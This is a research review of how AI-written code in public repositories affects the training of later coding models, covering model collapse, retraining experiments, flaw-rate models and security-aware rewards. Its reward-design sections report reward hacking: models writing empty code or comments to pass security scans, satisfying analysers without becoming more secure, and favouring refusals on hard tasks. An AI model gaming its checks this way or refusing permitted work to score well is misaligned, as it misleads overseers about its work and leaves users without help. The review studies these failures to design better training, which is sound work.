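Suppose a classifier flags 33% of new functions as AI-written, and tests show that it flags 90% of AI functions and 8% of human ones. The estimated AI share is (33 − 8)/(90 − 8), or about 30%. This correction depends on the false-positive rate staying the same over time. If people have picked up habits from AI and the classifier now flags 15% of their functions, the true share is (33 − 15)/(90 − 15), or 24%.

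The published version of the study estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. An earlier version gave 30.1% for December 2024. The share was about 24% in Germany, 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. GitHub newcomers in the United States used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced users. The classifier was trained on functions that older OpenAI models wrote in one go, so it may be less accurate on code from newer models or code that a person and an agent edited together. The data end just before coding agents became common.

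The best evidence for 2026 comes from the marks that agents leave on public commits and pull requests. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts 225.8 million marked commits and pull requests by November 30, 83% of them from Claude Code. Its *Coding Agents Index* (2026) put the total at 136.1 million on June 9. These totals mix different units, since Amplifying counts Codex in pull requests and Replit's agent in commits, which it saves after every prompt. Amplifying's *Methodology* says that its larger estimates can swing by 30% to 40% from one measurement to the next, so some of the growth may be noise.

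Shares are more useful than totals for judging a training set:

| What researchers counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US developers (Daniotti and colleagues) | End of 2024 | 29% |
| Commits in 1,226 established repositories (Horikawa and colleagues) | June 2025–Aug 2026 | 6% |
| Commits in World of Code projects with at least one AI-marked commit, excluding ordinary bots (Khosravani and Mockus) | March 2026 | 6.7% |
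| Public pull requests in 32 languages (Amplifying) | October 2026 | 30.1% |
| Pull requests on GitHub (GitHub) | September 2026 | Over 40% |

GitHub published its figure with *Octoverse* (2026), its annual review. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, and their share had risen from 17% in March. GitHub runs the site, so it may recognize agents that outsiders can't. But its figures imply up to 275 million pull requests a month, while Amplifying's data imply only about 46 million public ones. Most of the pull requests GitHub counted are therefore probably for private code, which public training sets do not contain.

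Amplifying's estimates also vary with the method. In samples of the newest pull requests, the marked share was 21% in August, 32.5% in late September and 17.8% at the end of November. Each sample covers about 1,000 requests, or roughly a minute of GitHub activity at current volumes. The monthly figure of 30.1% should be steadier because it covers every request in the languages Amplifying tracks.

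The commit totals disagree far more. Khosravani and Mockus found about 1.7 million Claude Code commits up to April 2026, while Amplifying's total in June was 104.9 million, about 60 times as many. World of Code lacks many recent commits and merges copies of the same project, and Claude Code commits grew rapidly in the two months between the figures, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 60. For 2025, by contrast, the independent AgentPack dataset contains 1.07 million edits by Claude Code, close to Khosravani and Mockus's figure. The number of agent commits in 2026 is very uncertain. Their share is also uncertain, because Khosravani and Mockus's 6.7% covers only projects with at least one AI-marked commit, and the marked share across the whole archive would be lower.

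New projects contain much more agent-written code than old ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found traces of agents in 72%, compared with 26% of older projects. Among new projects with traces, 41% had them in more than a fifth of their commits, twice the proportion among older ones.

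Robbes and colleagues also estimated how many projects they had missed. Of the new projects with an agent's configuration files, 27% had no marked commits. Assuming that agent use went unmarked equally often in projects without these files, they raised their adoption estimates to 76% for new projects and 33% for older ones. Their earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), had put adoption in established projects at 22% to 29%. A project counts as an adopter even if an agent wrote only a small part of it, so these figures don't measure how much code agents wrote.

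AI's share of new code also overstates its share of a whole training set, which includes older code. Suppose a company has ten years of human code, each year the same size, and adds a year in which AI wrote 40%. AI's share of the total is 0.4/11, or 3.6%. If the new year contains six times as much code as each earlier one, the share is 2.4/16, or 15%. Growth on that scale is realistic, as Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits on GitHub rose sixfold in a year, to 7.4 billion a month. AI's share would be higher still if the company favoured recent code so that its model knew current libraries.

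### Model collapse and the reply to it

A model trained on another model's output can inherit its mistakes and add new ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the articles, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They call this decline model collapse.

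When models learn from code written by earlier models, rare patterns disappear first. Suppose one program in 1,000 uses a certain library, and each model learns from 1,000 programs written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies perfectly, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the next model's sample contains no program using that library. Once the library is missing, later models can't learn it from their predecessors. Common patterns gradually take over, and errors in how each model learns speed this up.

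Shumailov and colleagues discarded the human text after the first round of their experiment. When they kept 10% of it in every round, the decline was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argues that discarding old data is unrealistic, because the internet keeps its older pages when new ones appear. The paper compares replacing the data in each round with adding the new data to everything before it. Its language models got worse when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated. Models that generate images and molecules broadly followed the same pattern.

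They also proved the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 50 rounds it is 50 times as large as after one. If each round adds an equal amount, the new data make up only 1/n of the total in round n, and their noise contributes about 1/n² to the error. The total is at most:

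1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times its level after the first round, however long the process continues.

This result is reassuring about code, because companies can keep their old copies of GitHub. However, it assumes that each round adds the same amount of data, whereas public code is growing very quickly. It also deals with random errors, which partly cancel out. If developers consistently prefer a certain flaw, adding more of their accepted code does not cancel it. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) disputes the usual account of the term "model collapse". For coding models, it is more useful to ask whether they get worse at tasks people need than whether they collapse.

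### Retraining on generated programs

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned four open coding models, with 1.1 to 7 billion weights, each on programs it had written itself. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs and a review rule selected 5,000 of them for training. Some runs had no review. Others used a fixed check, such as whether the program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. In a third group, the model scored its own programs, and only the top quarter went into training.

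The table shows the share of short Python problems that each model solved before the first round and after the fifth. For each type of review, it gives the version that did best on HumanEval+.

| Model | Problem set | Before | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | HumanEval+ | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| | MBPP+ | 29.4% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| StarCoder2 | HumanEval+ | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
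| | MBPP+ | 49.2% | 17.2% | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval+ | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| | MBPP+ | 58.2% | 8.2% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Code Llama | HumanEval+ | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| | MBPP+ | 38.8% | 21.4% | 9.0% | 17.5% |

Every model got much worse under every rule. Review sometimes slowed the decline and sometimes made it steeper. For Qwen2.5-Coder, requiring programs to compile raised the share of runnable training examples from 33% to 90%, but a program that runs can still give the wrong answer, and the model still lost about three quarters of its score on HumanEval+.

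Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs checks from outside the model. They support this with a proof about self-review. If the model writes a program c with probability p(c) and approves it with probability r(c), the program's share of the accepted code is:

p(c) × r(c) / average approval rate

Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct, and it approves 90% of both the correct and the incorrect ones. The accepted code is still 60% correct, so the review has not improved the share of correct code. Results under one of the self-review rules moved towards this case, as the model gave its own programs higher scores while fewer of them were correct.

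The proof is sound, but the experiment only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion. The fixed checks failed too, and self-review gave the best final score on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. No rule tested whether a program gave the right answer, the outside check that software projects rely on most. The researchers also added no human code after the start, so the set-up resembles Shumailov and colleagues' experiment more than a real training set. The experiment shows how quickly small models can deteriorate when trained on their own code, but not how quickly a company's next model would.

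### Variety and insecure patterns

The benchmarks in that experiment measure whether programs work, not how varied or secure they are. Song and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that variety should shrink. They represent each program as a list of numbers, so that a varied collection spreads out in many directions, and assume that each round multiplies the spread in each direction by a fixed factor. If one direction keeps all of its spread each round and another keeps 90%, then after five rounds the variance (the square of the spread) in the second direction falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original level. Real training may not follow this rule, so the argument shows how variety could shrink but isn't evidence that it has.

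Evidence from people using AI is mixed. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that, at the US level of AI use, developers tried 2.2% more libraries that were new to them or to the whole dataset, and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. This suggests that AI helps individuals explore, but the measure would not show whether developers were all moving towards the same few choices, which can happen even when each of them tries something new.

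Robbes and colleagues found that new projects using agents had more Rust, TypeScript, Python and shell scripts than older projects using agents, and less Java, C and C#. The new projects were overwhelmingly about AI, especially tools for agents. People who build such tools are keen to use them, so agents may not have caused these differences. Training data drawn mostly from recent code would still contain many agent frameworks and comparatively few banking systems.

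Insecure patterns could spread the same way as any other common pattern. If most new code in a training set builds database queries by joining strings, the next model will tend to do so too, and the safe version will become rarer in the code that people publish afterwards. The retraining experiment did not measure this. Audits have found that assistants produce insecure code and that some of it reaches public repositories, but not whether the next model learned insecure patterns from it. Researchers could test this by training two models on datasets that differ only in how much assistant-written code they contain, then comparing the security of the code the models write.

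### When AI-written code can be better than human code

The average public repository is not a high standard, since it may contain unfinished coursework, abandoned experiments and old code with known vulnerabilities. AI can also produce far more code than a company needs, so the company can be selective. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests reject 95% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 300 correct and 35 wrong ones pass. This cuts the share of wrong programs from 70% to about 10% without anyone having to read the code.

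Such selection has worked in practice. OpenHands improved its coding agent by fine-tuning a model on agent-written code that was still intact when merged. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on filtered web code plus textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval. SantaCoder, which is almost as large and was trained on ordinary public code, solved 18.9% in Song and colleagues' tests. GPT-3.5 was far more capable than the model it helped train, so this was closer to distillation than to training a model on the output of its equals.

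Selection removes only the faults that the selector can detect. If a fifth of the correct programs in the example are insecure and the tests check only normal behaviour, a fifth of the 300 that pass will still be insecure. The same applies when developers do the selecting. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that repeatedly retraining a generative model on the outputs people choose pushes it towards what those people prefer. This improves the code if developers prefer sound code, but makes flaws harder to notice if they prefer code that merely looks sound.

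### A simple model of the flaw rate

A small invented model shows how the amount of AI-written code and its quality work together. Suppose a share h of human code has a certain flaw, and AI wrote a share a of each new training set. The flaw rate in AI-written code is k times the rate in the data that the AI learned from. If the current training set has a flaw rate f, the next one has:

New rate = (1 − a)h + akf

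The human part contributes the same amount every time, while the AI part passes on the previous rate multiplied by k. The rate stops changing when the new rate equals f. Solving for f gives:

Long-run rate = (1 − a)h / (1 − ak)

This holds when ak is below 1. With h at 10%, the long-run rates are:

| AI's share of the training set (a) | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.2% | 10% | 10.9% |
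| 50% | 8.3% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 5.6% | 10% | 50% |

If k is 1, the flaw rate stays at 10% however much code AI writes. The larger AI's share of the code, the more a k above 1 raises the rate and a k below 1 lowers it. When AI writes 50% of the code, a k of 1.2 raises the long-run flaw rate only to 12.5%, because new human code keeps diluting the flaws. When AI writes 80%, the same k raises the rate to 50%.

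The worst case would take a long time to reach. With a at 80% and k at 1.2, the rate is 11.6% after one round, 17% after five and 30% after 17. A company that trained a new model every six months would need more than eight years to reach 30%, and might well notice the increase and change its approach. If ak is 1 or more, as when a is 90% and k is 1.2, the formula has no stable level and the rate keeps climbing. In reality, k would eventually have to fall because no more than 100% of code can be flawed.

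Acceptance and review both change k. Suppose 10% of the code in a model's training data is flawed, and the model writes flawed code at the same rate. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 100 are flawed. If developers accept 36% of the flawed suggestions and 30% of the sound ones, as in the earlier example, they accept 36 flawed and 270 sound suggestions. The accepted code is 11.8% flawed, so k is about 1.18. If reviewers then reject a third of the flawed suggestions and none of the sound ones, 24 flawed and 270 sound remain. The flaw rate falls to 8.2% and k to about 0.82.

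In this example, fairly modest review is enough to turn a loop that adds flaws into one that removes them. But only 44% of the 268 merged agent pull requests that Amplifying examined had a human reviewer other than the author. The sample came from repositories that belonged to organizations or had at least ten stars, where review is probably more common. Tuning a model for acceptance can raise k before any reviewer sees the code, if it teaches the model to write the flaws that developers tend to accept.

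The real value of k is unknown, and the nearest measurements fall on both sides of 1. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects, a ratio of 0.68. For another agent, OpenHands, the ratio was 1.34. They also found that when a person fixed a bug in a file, Claude Code had made the previous change to that file only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. Barrak and colleagues found almost no difference between agents and people in wasteful configuration patterns, while Xia and Miller found that agent-written code needed bug fixes about 1.5 times as often as human-written code.

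These ratios compare AI code with human code written at about the same time, whereas k compares it with the data the model learned from, so none of them measures k directly. The bug-fix measure from Khosravani and Mockus also counts only fixes by people, so it misses cases where an agent fixed its own mistake. Finally, k will differ from one flaw to another. Models avoid SQL injection in most tests but fail most tests for log injection, so an average across all flaws could look acceptable while one dangerous pattern spreads.

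To measure k for a particular flaw, a company could scan its training set, release the model, and later scan the code that the model's users publish, with the same tool and a similar mix of languages and tasks. The company would need to know which published code came from its model. It could use its own logs to identify that code for users who had agreed to this, but outside researchers would have to rely on the trailers and accounts that many developers switch off.

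## Rewards and data checks that reduce the problem

A company that trains on acceptances can correct for what developers overlook by changing the reward, so that it depends on more than whether a developer accepts the code, or by changing the code and user reactions it trains on. Researchers have tested the first approach far more than the second.

### Adding penalties to acceptance

The simplest correction combines acceptance with automatic checks. One possible reward for a suggestion is:

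Reward = A + 0.005K − 2F − wS

A is 1 if the developer accepts the suggestion and 0 otherwise. K is the number of characters still in place after ten minutes, F is the share of tests that fail, and S is the number of warnings from a static analysis tool. The weight w sets the penalty for each warning.

Of the two database queries in the earlier example, one developer accepts and keeps the 80-character line that joins strings, which triggers one warning. Another developer rejects the parameterized version.

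| | Joins strings | Uses parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (A) | 1 | 0 |
| Characters retained (K) | 80 | 0 |
| Share of tests failed (F) | 0 | 0 |
| Warnings (S) | 1 | 0 |
| Reward if w = 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reward if w = 2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The insecure line ranks first unless w is above 1.4. Retention makes this worse by adding 0.4 to the accepted line's score. Ordinary tests make no difference because secure and vulnerable programs usually behave identically on normal inputs (*DualGauge*, 2025).

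Even when w is 2, the secure line gets a reward of 0, the same as showing nothing, so training would discourage the insecure line without encouraging the secure one. The company could add a bonus for clean code, but that would also reward correct suggestions that nobody wants.

A very high w can also penalise sound code. If the analyser catches this flaw only half the time, w must exceed 2.8 for the average penalty to exceed the reward for acceptance and retention. At that weight, a sound line of the same length that triggers one false alarm scores −1.4 even if the developer accepts and keeps it.

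Companies already combine several signals, but GitHub's published reward criteria don't include security. Cursor adds rewards as its engineers notice bad habits in its model. For example, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments during training. This approach works only for faults that somebody notices.

### Training on tests and security scans

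Leading agents still need a security signal. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving AI-written code and re-ran many of the methods on current models. On SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark of feature requests, the leading models of October 2026 wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, measured the effect of adding a security score to the reward. They built an analyser that traces user input through a program to dangerous operations, such as database commands. The reward was a weighted average of the security score, which was 1 if the code passed the security scan and 0 if it failed, and the share of unit tests passed. Code that didn't run earned −1. They also trained models on each score alone. The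 table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 85 database tasks and 164 broader security tasks.

| Reward | Database: works | Database: passes scan | Database: both | Broader: works | Broader: passes scan | Broader: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65% | 88% | 59% | 30% | 39% | 11% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% | 78% | 35% | 29% |
| Scan only | 64% | 100% | 64% | 34% | 84% | 29% |
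| Tests and scan | 86% | 100% | 86% | 76% | 83% | 62% |

Training on tests alone made far more of the database programs work, but it also made almost all of them vulnerable. The same happened with two smaller models. Joining strings was presumably an easy way to pass the tests, and the reward didn't discourage it. Adding the scan removed the warnings and lowered correctness by only one or two percentage points.

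The researchers used the same analyser to train and grade the models, so the 100% means only that this analyser found nothing. Using the same analyser for both also biases another of their comparisons, in which training on the analyser beat training on security tests.

A model rewarded only for security can score well without writing useful code. In an early experiment on a different dataset, Yao and colleagues' model learned to write empty programs or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) report the same behaviour in *PurpCode*. They then gave a reward of 1 only to answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 to refusals without code, since a model should refuse to write malicious programs. This still favours refusal on hard tasks. A model with a 70% chance of writing secure code would average 0.7 by trying and 0.8 by refusing. Liu and colleagues also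 trained on ordinary coding problems and penalized refusals of harmless security questions, and their final model refused fewer harmless requests than before.

A security score can also have no effect. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that gives 60% of the weight to tests and 40% to Bandit, a security scanner for Python. In a pilot evaluation, Bandit found no problems in any model's programs, so every program would have earned the same 0.4 for security, even if it failed every test.

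### Fewer warnings, similar security

Kadam provides a stricter test because the evaluation included measures not used in the reward. Kadam trained two versions of Gemma 4, Google's open model, to write code that passed tests and triggered no analyser warnings. Before and after training, each model wrote four programs per task, and software kept the one with the fewest warnings among those that passed the visible tests.

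| Measure | Gemma 31B, before → after | Gemma 26B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with a security warning | 35.6% → 27.7% | 38.3% → 28.9% |
| Programs that worked and passed security tests | 55.4% → 56.2% | 50.4% → 53.2% |
| Server applications that worked and withstood attacks | 40.1% → 38.2% | 37.1% → 38.5% |

Warnings clearly fell, but every change in the other two rows was within the margin of error. The models had apparently learned to satisfy the analyser more than to write secure code. The evidence is not conclusive, because the three measures use different tasks and the margins of error for the security tests are 7 to 8 percentage points. Training had no clear effect on correctness on problems from programming contests held after both models' training data ended.

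Published security methods show the same pattern. Kadam compared 29 of them with choosing the best of about four programs. Twenty-three produced fewer warnings than this baseline, but only six produced more programs that both worked and were secure.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found that analysers overestimated the security of three older methods by a factor of 7 to 21. Between 37% and 60% of the programs rated secure did not work. The paper used a strict standard, counting a program as secure and working only if every analyser, every test and an AI judge agreed.

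A model can remove warnings without removing flaws because analysers detect some kinds of flaws better than others. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that they are good at spotting dangerous code that is present, such as a database query built from strings. A missing check often leaves no pattern to match. A model could therefore clear every warning from a web application while leaving its administration page open to anyone.

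Tests that simulate attacks avoid some of this, but they can also mislead. *DualGauge* gives an example in which a secure program and a vulnerable one both return nothing when asked for a forbidden file. The vulnerable one opens the file before failing, which a test that checks only the output would miss.

Ordinary tests have gaps too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that deliberately wrong patches could pass the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2 and on 9 of 112 tasks from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark.

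Some developers of coding models therefore inspect solutions that pass the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second model that reads these solutions alongside the tests and gives zero reward to any solution it classifies as cheating. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team monitors the agent's whole run and penalizes steps that match known shortcuts. Such a monitor can miss shortcuts not on its list.

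Choosing among several programs was the more reliable correction in Kadam's experiments. Having Gemma write four programs and keeping the best raised the share of its server applications that worked and withstood attacks by about seven percentage points, without extra training. For the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the gain was two points, which could be chance. The method takes four times as much computation and may be too slow for completions that must appear while somebody is typing.

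### Model graders

A language model used as a grader can judge code that no analyser has a rule for, including fragments that don't compile. It can also score suggestions that users rejected or never saw. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, running the code often gives no reliable signal for finding or repairing vulnerabilities, and some recent systems use trained graders to set rewards.

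In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a grader to detect vulnerabilities and used its verdicts as a reward. To keep the model from gaining reward by writing empty code, they compared each new program with the one the model wrote before training. A correctly formatted program scores 8 if the grader finds it secure and it has the same length and structure as the original. An insecure program of the same length scores 2, and an empty one scores −3.

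For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 52.4% to 46.0%, averaged over two benchmarks. The average score for working code barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.3%. Two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, reduced that score to 40.4% and 37.2%. On one benchmark, another AI model judged whether the code worked, so the scores for working code depend partly on that model's judgments.

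The improvement is notable because the grader made so many mistakes. On four sets of labelled code, it caught 81% of the vulnerable programs, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. If half the programs in such a set are vulnerable, these figures imply that the grader passes about 44% of the safe programs and 19% of the vulnerable ones. That gap is large enough to train on, but the model also loses reward for a lot of safe code. Wu and colleagues told the grader which weakness to look for in each task, and it was less accurate without that hint.

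Graders also have biases that users don't. They can favour longer answers or answers written by the same model that is grading. Kadam cites a study in which an AI judge's readability scores barely correlated with people's (0.02). Scores from Kadam's own judge, which corrected for length, had a correlation of 0.72 with the average of two people's ratings, compared with 0.66 between the two people. A company can check for self-preference by using a second grader from another vendor, as Kadam did.

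Calibrating a grader on past acceptances, as GitHub did for its latest model, brings back some of the original problem. If developers accepted insecure queries, a grader calibrated to match their decisions will approve insecure queries too. Correcting this requires grader instructions or another check that penalizes the flaw.

### Giving some reactions more weight

A company can also keep using user reactions but give some more weight than others. No maker of coding assistants appears to have published a test of the adjustments below, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

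Pressing Tab after half a second is weaker evidence of quality than pressing it after a careful read. The company could weight each acceptance by the time the suggestion was on screen divided by the time people normally need to read that much code, capped at 1. If an 80-character line normally takes four seconds to read, accepting it after one second would get a weight of 0.25.

But developers also accept a line quickly when it is what they were about to type, and they may pause because something interrupted them. The weight could even favour confusing code, which takes longer to read than clear code of the same length. A longer inspection doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either, as the students' mistakes in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed.

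A vendor could address the distortion from quotas by separating voluntary from compelled use. It could ask customers which accounts have a quota, or look for signs such as a rush of requests just before a monthly deadline. It could then leave the compelled sessions out of training and report A/B test results separately for each group. But reluctant users may be the people the assistant helps least, and a model trained only on voluntary users' reactions would learn little about the work where it fails.

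Rejections also need care, since about a third of the rejected pull requests that Peralta and colleagues examined showed no reason for the rejection. These can be treated as missing data and left out of the reward instead of being scored −1. This works if maintainers' silence is unrelated to code quality. If they tend to close the worst requests without comment, the agent isn't penalized for its worst work.

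A compromise is to scale the penalty by the estimated chance that the agent was at fault. Among the rejections with a visible reason, 53% were clear failures by the agent, so an unexplained rejection might score −0.53. Test results or a grader could adjust the estimate for each request. There is some support for this from the Qwen team, which got a better model by reducing the weight of work that users criticized than by discarding it.

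### Checking the training data

Changing one company's reward does not reduce the flawed code that other companies' users publish, so the company also has to check the code it collects.

Authorship records would let a model developer limit the share of AI-written code in its training data, or measure whether that code has more flaws than the rest. Today's records mostly show that an agent took part in a commit, without identifying the lines it wrote. More detailed records are technically possible, since VS Code already tracks, for 15 minutes, which characters came from a suggestion. When the developer commits the file, the editor could record which suggested passages remain, along with the model's name and version. Companies that collect code would then have to copy this record too.

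Developers also have a reason to hide records of AI authorship. In Barrak and colleagues' data, the gap between agents' and people's merge rates within a repository was much larger when the agent's involvement was disclosed. Researchers have used authorship records to count AI-written code, but nobody appears to have measured whether selecting training data with these records improves the next model.

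Scanning does not depend on developers' honesty, but current scanners miss many vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues took 8,005 pieces of Python code from a public database of known vulnerabilities and ran them through Amazon's CodeGuru analyser, which confirmed only 1,934 (24%) as vulnerable. Some of the others may have been vulnerable only in combination with code elsewhere in the project, but a company that scanned its training files one at a time would have the same problem.

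Even a weak scanner can stop flaws from multiplying. In the earlier model, AI wrote 80% of the training set and its code had 1.2 times the flaw rate of the data it learned from, so the flaw rate eventually reached 50%. If a scanner removed 24% of the flawed code, and no sound code, before every round of training, the long-run rate would be about 6%. This holds only for flaws the scanner can detect. A flaw it never catches, such as a missing authorization check, would still spread to 50% of the code, while the company's scans showed steady improvement.

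Kadam also fine-tuned the two Gemma models only on programs that passed tests and triggered no warnings. This reduced the share of the programs they wrote that had a security warning by 3.5 and 7.5 percentage points. As with the reward, the number of programs that worked and withstood attacks did not clearly change.

Keeping older human-written code in the training data limits every kind of flaw that AI adds, including those that scanners miss. It also requires no authorship records, because code published before 2021 was almost all written by humans. In the earlier example, AI wrote 15% of a training set with ten ordinary years of human code and one much larger recent year. Counting each example from the older years twice would reduce AI's share to 9%.

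The experiments on model collapse support keeping old data, but old code has faults such as outdated libraries and vulnerabilities that people have since learned to avoid. GitHub chose modern code for the late round of pretraining to train its completion model on current libraries and syntax. A company could use older code earlier in pretraining and finish with recent, scanned code, though the last code used in training may have the most influence on the model's output.
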